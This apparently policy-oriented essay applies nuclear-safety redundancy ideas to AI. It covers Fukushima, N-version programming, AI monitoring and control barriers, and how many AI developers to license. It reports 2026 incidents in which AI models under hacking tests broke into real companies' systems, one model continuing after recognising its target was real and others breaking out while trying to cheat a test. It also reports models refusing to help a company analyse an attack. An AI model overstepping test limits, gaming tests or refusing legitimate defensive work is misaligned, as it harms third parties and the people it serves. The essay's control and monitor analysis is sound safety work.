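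The designs also differed among the seven plants with Combustion Engineering reactors. Three had one steam-driven pump and one electric pump, and three had one steam-driven pump and two electric pumps. The seventh, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, had two steam-driven pumps for each reactor, which would run without electricity but could both stop if the steam supply failed. Only one of the seven had a system that started automatically.

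A pump that runs on steam can still depend on electricity, for example to open its valves. A study by the vendor Babcock & Wilcox, preserved by the NRC, found that some plants' auxiliary feedwater systems could not operate at all after a loss of AC power. A power cut could therefore disable both the main and auxiliary feedwater at such a plant.

Some plants also had a different kind of backup, high-pressure pumps that could push water through the reactor itself, although this might spill radioactive water onto the containment floor. According to OTA, pumping water this way was the main means of removing heat early in the Three Mile Island accident.

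OTA noted that the NRC could not say which feedwater systems were good enough, because it had no reliability goal for them. The NRC soon set a goal that an acceptable system should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 attempts. Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Youngblood and Papazoglou worked, checked applicants' calculations for the NRC and repeated some of them using standard failure rates.

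One train typically failed at least once in 100 attempts. Two trains that didn't need emergency AC power could approach one failure in 10,000 attempts, but usually could not do better. Youngblood and Papazoglou also suspected that some applicants had underestimated connected human errors. For example, a worker who leaves a valve closed on one train may do the same on the next.

A plant may have several backup systems but run their cables through the same room. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled many of the plant's safety systems. Operators had to cool the fuel with equipment that the plant did not classify as safety equipment, in an arrangement nobody had thought would be needed. West German utilities gave their American-designed reactors an extra cooling system in a bunker,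 separate from the safety systems meant to handle a loss of coolant.

### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut all outside power to the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The plant had thirteen emergency diesel generators, and the twelve that were not under maintenance took over. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high reached the plant, which had prepared for about 6 meters, and only one generator kept supplying power.

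The generators differed in design and location. Most used seawater for cooling, and they stopped because the tsunami flooded them or their seawater pumps. Two others were air-cooled and stayed dry in a separate building, but they failed anyway because water reached the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. A reviewer who looked only at the generators would have missed this weakness.

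The surviving generator was also air-cooled and belonged to reactor 6. Workers used it to supply power to reactors 5 and 6, and neither melted down. Both had also been shut down for maintenance before the earthquake, so their fuel was producing much less heat.

Reactors 1, 2 and 3 all melted down. The flood disabled the batteries at reactors 1 and 2, while those at reactor 3 lasted more than a day. Reactor 1 had isolation condensers, which need no pumps, but without battery power the operators couldn't reliably control the valves or tell whether they were open.

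Since 1988, American regulators had required each plant to show that it could cope with a loss of all AC power for a set time, often four or eight hours. The rule assumed that someone would restore power before the time ran out, but at Fukushima restoring it took more than a week.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to plan a three-stage response to a longer loss of power. A plant first uses its installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally equipment from elsewhere. The industry set up two national centers that can deliver equipment to any plant within about a day. Other orders required better instruments for used-fuel pools and stronger vents at reactors with containments like those at Fukushima.

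The NRC made the main requirements permanent in 2019, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove a general requirement to protect the emergency equipment against newly estimated flood and earthquake hazards. The majority preferred to decide plant by plant whether more protection was necessary. This makes the equipment less certain to survive, because a flood that damages a plant could also disable its portable pumps.

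Japan created a new regulator in 2012. Its July 2013 rules required plants to prepare for larger tsunamis and to have backup power in separate places. France required every reactor to have an additional diesel generator, protected against extreme earthquakes and floods. EDF set up a team that can bring equipment and staff to any of its plants.

### Programs that fail on the same input

Backups can fail together because of a shared physical cause, such as flooding, or because their designers independently made the same mistake. In *N-version programming*, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs contain different errors. Engineers had already used pairs of programs to control parts of the Airbus A310's wings and to run Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the programs'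 outputs differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defense problem. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment began.

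Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. The difference was far too large to be chance, and they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

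In one pair of programs, the one written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and the one written in California failed on all of them. Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical errors. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

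The experiment's published counts imply that a second program helped a great deal, though less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, that 13 would have been less than one. In the terms of the beta-factor model, an average program shared about 2% of its failures with any given other program.

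Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced one made mistakes that others also made. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on the method in systems where failure could kill people until there was more evidence.

AI has made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if the same AI model writes every version, the versions may contain the same mistakes.

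### Backups for controlling an AI model

An AI developer can control a powerful model by monitoring what it does, isolating it from outside systems, shutting it down and having people intervene. A developer that cites these barriers in a safety case should be able to answer the same questions as a reactor designer.

The developer might use a second AI model as the monitor. If it is a copy of the first, it may overlook the same things, and even models from different companies can make similar mistakes. A single failure could also defeat both isolation and shutdown if the command to stop a model passes through a network that the model can control.

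Human oversight often depends on monitoring. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of dangerous actions, and human reviewers recognize 90% of the dangerous actions they see. If reviewers check everything and either they or the monitor can stop an action, only 0.5% of dangerous actions get through. But if reviewers see only what the monitor flags, and an action is stopped only if they confirm it is dangerous, 14.5% get through. The developer could advertise two barriers in both cases. Since reviewers can't read everything a heavily used model does, they should at least check a random sample of what the monitor did not flag.

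The developer should test the monitor with planted misbehavior and practice shutdowns. A reviewer should also ask how long a model can keep running after its monitor fails. In many reactors, the control rods fall into the core when the power fails. An AI developer could likewise make the model stop automatically whenever monitoring stops.

The beta-factor model is less useful for barriers meant to control an AI, because an AI that is trying to get around them might find the one fault they share. Records of accidental failures could therefore make the barriers look safer than they are.

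### One testing contractor, several AI developers

In 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability reached computer systems outside the tests. Developers run these tests in simulated networks before they release a model. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, several developers used the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees.

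Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which its models gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

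On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's test environment and broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report in which a Meta spokesperson blamed a similar breach on a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular attributed all four AI labs' breaches to the same issue.

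The evidence is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which name Irregular in their own reports. Meta's and Google's confirmations come through the press, but they agree with Irregular's account. Four developers with separately trained models therefore had a common-cause failure. If a regulator had permitted four developers in order to guard against shared faults, it would have had no such protection in these tests.

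Irregular and Anthropic both attribute the incidents to unintended internet access, but it is less clear how much else the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

The barriers within each of Anthropic's tests also depended on one another. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had removed the safeguards it puts on public models. That left the isolation, the instructions and the models' own judgment. The isolation and the instructions both relied on the mistaken belief that there was no internet access, and the false instructions then misled the models. One model continued after recognizing that its target was real, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest model stopped.

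No one noticed the three incidents until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The earliest had happened in April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations by then, and neither had detected the intrusion. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and were hard to spot because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

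Sharing a contractor also helped spread the warning. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The public found out much more slowly. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's confirmation came six weeks later. A regulator could avoid this delay by requiring developers to name their testing contractors, and contractors to report any fault to every client and to the regulator.

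Some other incidents that summer had different causes. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access so that its tests would be realistic, but didn't explain how they could use it. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded the limits of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. The institute's security monitoring detected the activity three days after the tests began, and staff contained it in about an hour.

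In July OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the models were trying to cheat on the test and got out through a previously unknown flaw. Nobody had left a connection open by mistake, so better supervision of contractors would not have prevented this.

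These cases raise the question of who may remove a barrier, as well as how many there are. In August Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about its isolation, its real-time detection and how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it approves such tests and internet access, and when a test must stop.

Hugging Face also needed a backup while defending itself against an attack. It first asked Anthropic's models to help analyze the attack, but their safeguards treated the request as an attempt to carry one out, and the models refused. After a second Anthropic model also failed to help, the company switched to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had different restrictions, and that model helped.

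## How many AI developers to permit

A regulator of advanced AI would face a choice like the nuclear one between a single reactor design and several. But AI developers are racing to be first, and a serious failure by one of them could in principle harm people everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether several developers, a few or only one would be safest.

### Several developers, a few or one

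Much of the case for permitting only a few developers comes from economic models of races. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms competing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They find that merging firms makes the race safer in some circumstances. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the means for both safety and progress. A government that did this would have to choose which companies to keep, so limiting the number of developers fits well with strict vetting.

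Forethought, a research institute that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has published arguments for the other two positions. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, tentatively favors several competing projects under good regulation, mainly because a single project would concentrate power.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors one project run by a coalition of democracies. The proposal is based on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that built a satellite network in the 1960s. Nine countries would found the project, and members would ban anyone else from training the largest AI models without the project's approval. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the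 agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers.

A monopoly like this could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing to a rival, and no single country would fully control the result. The proposal's author worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

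### What would change with one Western project

Davidson and Hadshar ask what would happen if the American government merged all Western AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. They compare the effects on racing, power and security.

A single project would have no Western rival to race, though teams inside it might still compete. But regulation could also slow a race between several companies, and competition can sometimes improve safety, since companies may look for faults in each other's systems or publish safety research to appear more responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because pooling Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, or it could provoke China to speed up.

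A single project would have more power than any of several competitors, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. Its leaders might secretly train the AI to favor them, which could help them seize control of the government. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to others. Congress could require it to share access and accept oversight, but Davidson and Hadshar question whether such a powerful project would obey.

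A single AI project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more tempting target for thieves. A commenter on the article gave a hypothetical example in which a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects and a 33% chance of theft at each, the thief has a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. One of the authors replied that the American government could probably protect two to five projects to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps to the fifth.

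Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a single project is probably worse than several, but warn against being very confident either way. They think how well a government designs its chosen arrangement matters more than whether it chooses one project or several.

Their conclusion depends partly on how dangerous they expect AI to be. They put the chance of catastrophe from *misaligned* AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% might accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk even modestly.

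Another commenter thought the article had missed a merger's main effect, which would be to greatly slow AI progress. The commenter pointed to nuclear fusion, where progress slowed after governments put most of their money into one type of reactor. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. Davidson and Hadshar had counted slower progress mainly as a disadvantage against China, but it would also leave more time for safety research.

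### Draws from an urn

The most important objection to permitting several AGI projects is that each one adds another chance that somebody builds a misaligned system. The commenter who made this argument compares each project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some bad ones. The commenter also believes that destroying is easier than defending, so a safe AI built three months before a dangerous one would not protect people much. The argument applies even if the projects don't race, but racing would make it stronger because hurried developers are more likely to build misaligned systems.

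Davidson replied that one good project might save everyone. It could share a method for making AI safe, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous, or show that a careful company can still make money. He would rather have five projects of which two succeed than a single project with a two-in-five chance of succeeding.

The commenter doubted that companies would share valuable methods with competitors. Davidson agreed that one bad project could matter more once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

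Suppose five independent projects each have a 40% chance of making their AI safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success protects everyone, but much worse if a single failure harms everyone.

The projects may also succeed or fail together, for example because they all use the same training method. In the middle row below, there is a 50% chance that all five share one outcome and a 50% chance that their outcomes are independent.

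| How the outcomes are related | At least one succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92% | 1% |
| Half the time identical | 66% | 21% |
| Always identical | 40% | 40% |

Nobody knows whether one success would protect everyone or one failure would harm everyone. If these are the only two possibilities, five projects are safer than one when the chance that a single success protects everyone is above about 43%. Correlation between the projects' outcomes doesn't change this threshold, but it makes the choice matter less, and if the outcomes are identical, five projects are exactly as safe as one.

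The calculation assumes that each project has a 40% chance of success regardless of how many projects there are. If racing lowers that chance below about 10%, five projects are worse than one, even when a single success would protect everyone.

### Why teams in a race cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of how racing affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

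A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks, because a team gains at most one point by skipping all precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

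In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team. The cost is a more dangerous AI in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

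*s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win. A team that will probably lose gives up little by making its own AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve versions in which each team knows its own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
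|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A regulator might therefore gain as much from agreements to share the benefits of AI as from limiting the number of teams. Greater skill also reduces the risk. If μ rises from 2 to 5, the five teams in the first row choose complete safety even at full enmity.

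More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. Only teams with low capability take risks in this version, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

The model assumes that the race happens once and ends when somebody wins, that only the winner's safety matters, and that no regulator intervenes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that it also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. In reality, companies have released many generations of AI models and can learn from each other's failures, at least until one is catastrophic.

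### What later race models add

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and the chance of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. A firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it might as well try to win.

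The same threshold affects whether more resources make the race safer. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. This is the basis for Dziuda's suggestion to limit the number of competitors but support them. For the same reason, restricting every developer's computing power could increase the risk if only a few developers remain.

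Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the number of AI labs with the speed at which they work. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, roughly the expected number of catastrophes, by at least:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly rate at which future income loses value to them. κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's share of the industry's value. The required reduction is 5.0 percentage points for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Under a rule that set the same pace for every lab, a reduction of only 0.25 points would make the delay acceptable.

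| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 81% |
| Any number, under one common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures depend on assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs use half their computing power for research. The fifth lab makes no difference only because four labs already race as fast as the model allows. Gan also keeps the total danger at a given speed fixed as labs join, so the table shows only how extra labs change each other's behavior. In the cases Gan calculated where each lab adds its own danger, risk still rises with the number of labs.

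In this model, a common rule on speed lowers risk far more than removing one competitor does. But the rule is extreme, stretching the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to almost six years. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, not much lower than with two racing labs. One lab slowing down alone lowers risk about a quarter as much as the full rule would.

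*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives somewhat more reason to expect companies to slow down voluntarily. In its model, two tied firms can both pause when AI is slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but they race when it is far more capable. Gan cites Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model cannot cooperate. A regulator that wants companies to agree on a pace probably needs them to show each other what they have built.

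In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms deciding whether to release an AI now or test it first, when the firm that releases first gets more customers. They find that a race to release too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect a strong rival.

Similar technology can also make both firms too cautious, because each would like to learn from the other's release. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after it does some harm, so such learning does not help with an irreversible catastrophe.

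There is little evidence from outside these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and they took more risks when they were losing. Companies might behave differently because they have managers, lawyers and customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that firms that invest heavily in safety may fall behind faster rivals, and it finds limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over time.

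All of these models treat safety mainly as a cost. If customers prefer safer AI and can recognize it, competition could improve safety instead. In the discussion below the Forethought article, the commenter who had proposed the urn argument later noted that several companies had released AI models that plainly lied, and that customers used them anyway because the models were so capable. OpenAI did withdraw a model version that flattered users too much. Customers can push companies to fix faults they notice, but can't easily tell whether an AI model would behave dangerously in a rare situation.

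Davidson agreed that this evidence weakened the case for competition, and other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

### When any developer can act alone

A careful developer can also cause harm by deliberately doing something it mistakenly thinks is beneficial. Suppose several developers have similar models and each must decide whether to publish its model's weights, which nobody can take back. If publishing would do more harm than good, one overly optimistic developer is enough to cause the harm.

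Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Let *V* be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of *N* developers estimates *V* with an independent random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance that at least one developer acts is:

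1 − F(−*V*)ᴺ

If the errors follow a bell curve and the action is harmful by one standard deviation (the typical size of an error), a single developer will mistakenly act 16% of the time. With five equally careful developers, the chance that at least one acts is 58%.

The formula resembles the urn argument, but the remedies differ. More careful engineering reduces the number of bad balls in the urn. The unilateralist's curse comes from disagreement among well-meaning people, so Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each person give some weight to the others' judgment, for example by following a majority vote. If at least three of the five developers had to favor publication, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to about 3%.

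A regulator could therefore permit five developers but require joint approval for actions that nobody can undo. It should not give every developer a veto, because one overly pessimistic developer could block something useful. The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent, so a vote won't help much if all five rely on the same flawed safety test.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

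Having several developers offers less protection if their models fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-choice question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

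Models from the same company or with similar architectures made more of the same mistakes. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. It also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves, which is a problem if one company's model monitors another's.

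Faulty questions could explain some of this agreement, because good models may all give the same sensible answer that the test marks wrong. Wrong answers on a test are also very different from attempts to escape human control. Still, developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, and several used the same contractor for their hacking tests, so a regulator probably shouldn't treat five developers as five independent attempts at safety.

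When AI developers are likely to succeed or fail together, permitting more of them does less to raise the chance that at least one succeeds or that at least one fails. The effects of competition and concentrated power then matter more to the decision, since five companies can race each other even if their models are similar.

### The quality mix among AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In December 2025, its *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, got grades in the D range. No developer scored above a D on its plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI more capable than people.

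The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer with good practices but little public documentation may get low grades. They are also weak evidence of how likely each developer is to make a powerful AI safe. But they suggest that developers vary widely in quality and that even the best fall far short of what the experts want.

Suppose five developers' chances of success are 70%, 55%, 40%, 25% and 10%, which again average 40%, and that their outcomes are independent.

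| Permitted developers | At least one succeeds | All of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | 70% | 70% |
| The best two | 87% | 39% |
| The best three | 92% | 15% |
| All five | 95% | 0.4% |

Adding the three weakest developers raises the chance of at least one success by only 8 percentage points, but almost eliminates the chance that all five succeed. The best number to permit again depends on how likely it is that one success protects everyone, rather than that one failure harms everyone. One developer is best if that likelihood is below about 66%, two or three are best if it is between about 66% and 85%, and all five are best if it is higher. When the developers were equally good, an intermediate number was never best, so the case for permitting two or three depends on how much the developers differ in quality.

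How many developers to permit also depends on whether the regulator can tell which are best. If it chose two at random, there would be, on average, a 65% chance that at least one succeeds and a 15% chance that both do.

### How many developers there are to limit

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. But it describes the market as highly oligopolistic because entry is so expensive. Only six companies signed the voluntary White House safety accord of September 2026. Five of them develop leading models (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth is the chip maker Nvidia. No Chinese developers signed.

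High costs may therefore keep the number of leading developers low without any official limit. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that costs will reduce that number to one. If total revenue is more than twice the cost of training an AGI, two companies can split it equally and both make a profit.

The number of developers is harder to control when some publish their model weights. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. With a lag that short, a limit on the number of leading developers would not confine a dangerous ability to a few of them for long unless it also restricted the publication of weights. An American limit would not bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

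In Gan's model, publication can also slow a race. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and each would prefer the pace set by the common rule. But companies publish late and keep some research private, so they still gain from racing. The model covers only the danger from development itself, not what criminals or foreign governments might do with the published work.

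## How a license for AI developers would work

As of early December 2026, no American or European law required a developer to get permission before training or releasing a general-purpose AI model. The American government nevertheless kept two leading models from most customers that summer. To create a formal license, a legislature would have to decide what it covers, when a developer needs it, which developers are large enough to need it, and who judges applications.

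### The company, the model or the use

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, left most of these choices open. It called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. That could be a license to release the most capable models, and perhaps to train them, or an agency that finds and punishes violations. The paper argued that these models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly.

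Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a license for each model, based on how the FAA certifies a type of aircraft. Salvador considers this feasible partly because leading models cost so much to train (over $100 million each at the time) that a regulator would have few to review and could examine each closely.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. They compare AI models with drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before companies can sell them. A pill has the same formula in every pharmacy, but developers keep updating their models and customers connect them to other software, so it is hard to define what the regulator has approved. Nobody has a full list of the harms to test for. A model can also harm people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly hurts those who take it. Responsibility may be divided among the developer,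 a cloud company and the business that built an app. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they want regulators to learn from other AI rules and better tests first. Similarly, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill proposed a testing program whose results officials would use to recommend licensing requirements.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues for regulating companies rather than individual models. Training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers now also improve answers by using more computation when the model runs. Some dangers, such as weak security or careless internal use of unreleased models, aren't specific to any single model. The argument is for regulation in general and doesn't depend on a license.

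Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a ten-year charter, modeled on national bank charters. Executives would have to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and doesn't define "AI company," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

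A government can also license particular uses of AI, as California does with driverless cars. The regulator then knows roughly which accidents to look for. But this kind of license does not stop someone from using a general-purpose model for hacking, because that person will not apply for one.

A sensible license would combine a thorough examination of the company with a quicker check of each new model, because a company's security and its way of handling faults last longer than any one model. Each model still needs the check, since even a careful company can train one with abilities it didn't expect.

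### Before training or before release

Salvador's scheme begins before the model exists:

1. The developer describes the model, the training timetable, its safety and security measures, and how it expects the model's abilities to grow. If the regulator is satisfied, it authorizes training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to test each one.
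3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for releasing it and keeping it safe afterward.

The license would start this early mainly because an unreleased model can do harm. The July breach of Hugging Face involved such a model, so a license that applied only at release would not have covered it.

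Officials can't test a model before it is trained. The NRC can approve a reactor from drawings because engineers can calculate much of how it will behave. Nobody can predict a model's abilities nearly as well from a training plan. A training permit would therefore mostly concern security, monitoring and stopping points. For example, the regulator could require the developer to pause if the partly trained model turns out to be much better at hacking than forecast.

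Salvador expects five difficulties. Developers might use models without permission inside the company. Regulators need a complete list of requirements, and experiments that reliably test them. A threshold based on computation might not filter out safe models well, and the process could slow American innovation. The requirements and experiments are probably the hardest part, since the regulator has no basis for a decision without them.

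### Which developers would need one

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models from 12 developers worldwide by June 2025, though some of those developers might not offer their models in Europe.

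California's threshold is ten times as high, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That probably leaves fewer than ten companies. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, groups developers into tiers by size. One of its sponsors said it focuses on a "handful of companies," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

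China has no high threshold, so its rules cover many AI services. Generative AI services for the public must pass a security assessment and register, and the country's internet regulator had registered 302 by the end of 2024. The assessments deal largely with forbidden content, which is easier to check at that scale than whether a model could escape human control.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does the developer need permission first? |
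|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | No |
| Sanders and Casar bills | Systems above 10²⁵ | No such system allowed until a federal review process exists |
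| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Every AI company | Yes |

Landes reports the terms of the Sanders and Casar bills, which include prison sentences of up to 20 years, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As companies buy more chips, more of them cross it, including some whose models are by then ordinary. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Anderljung and colleagues expected this problem. They suggested computation only as a first guide and admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law.

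The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The summary doesn't mention lowering them. If officials can't lower them, they could drop companies that no longer matter, but would need Congress to add a small company that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

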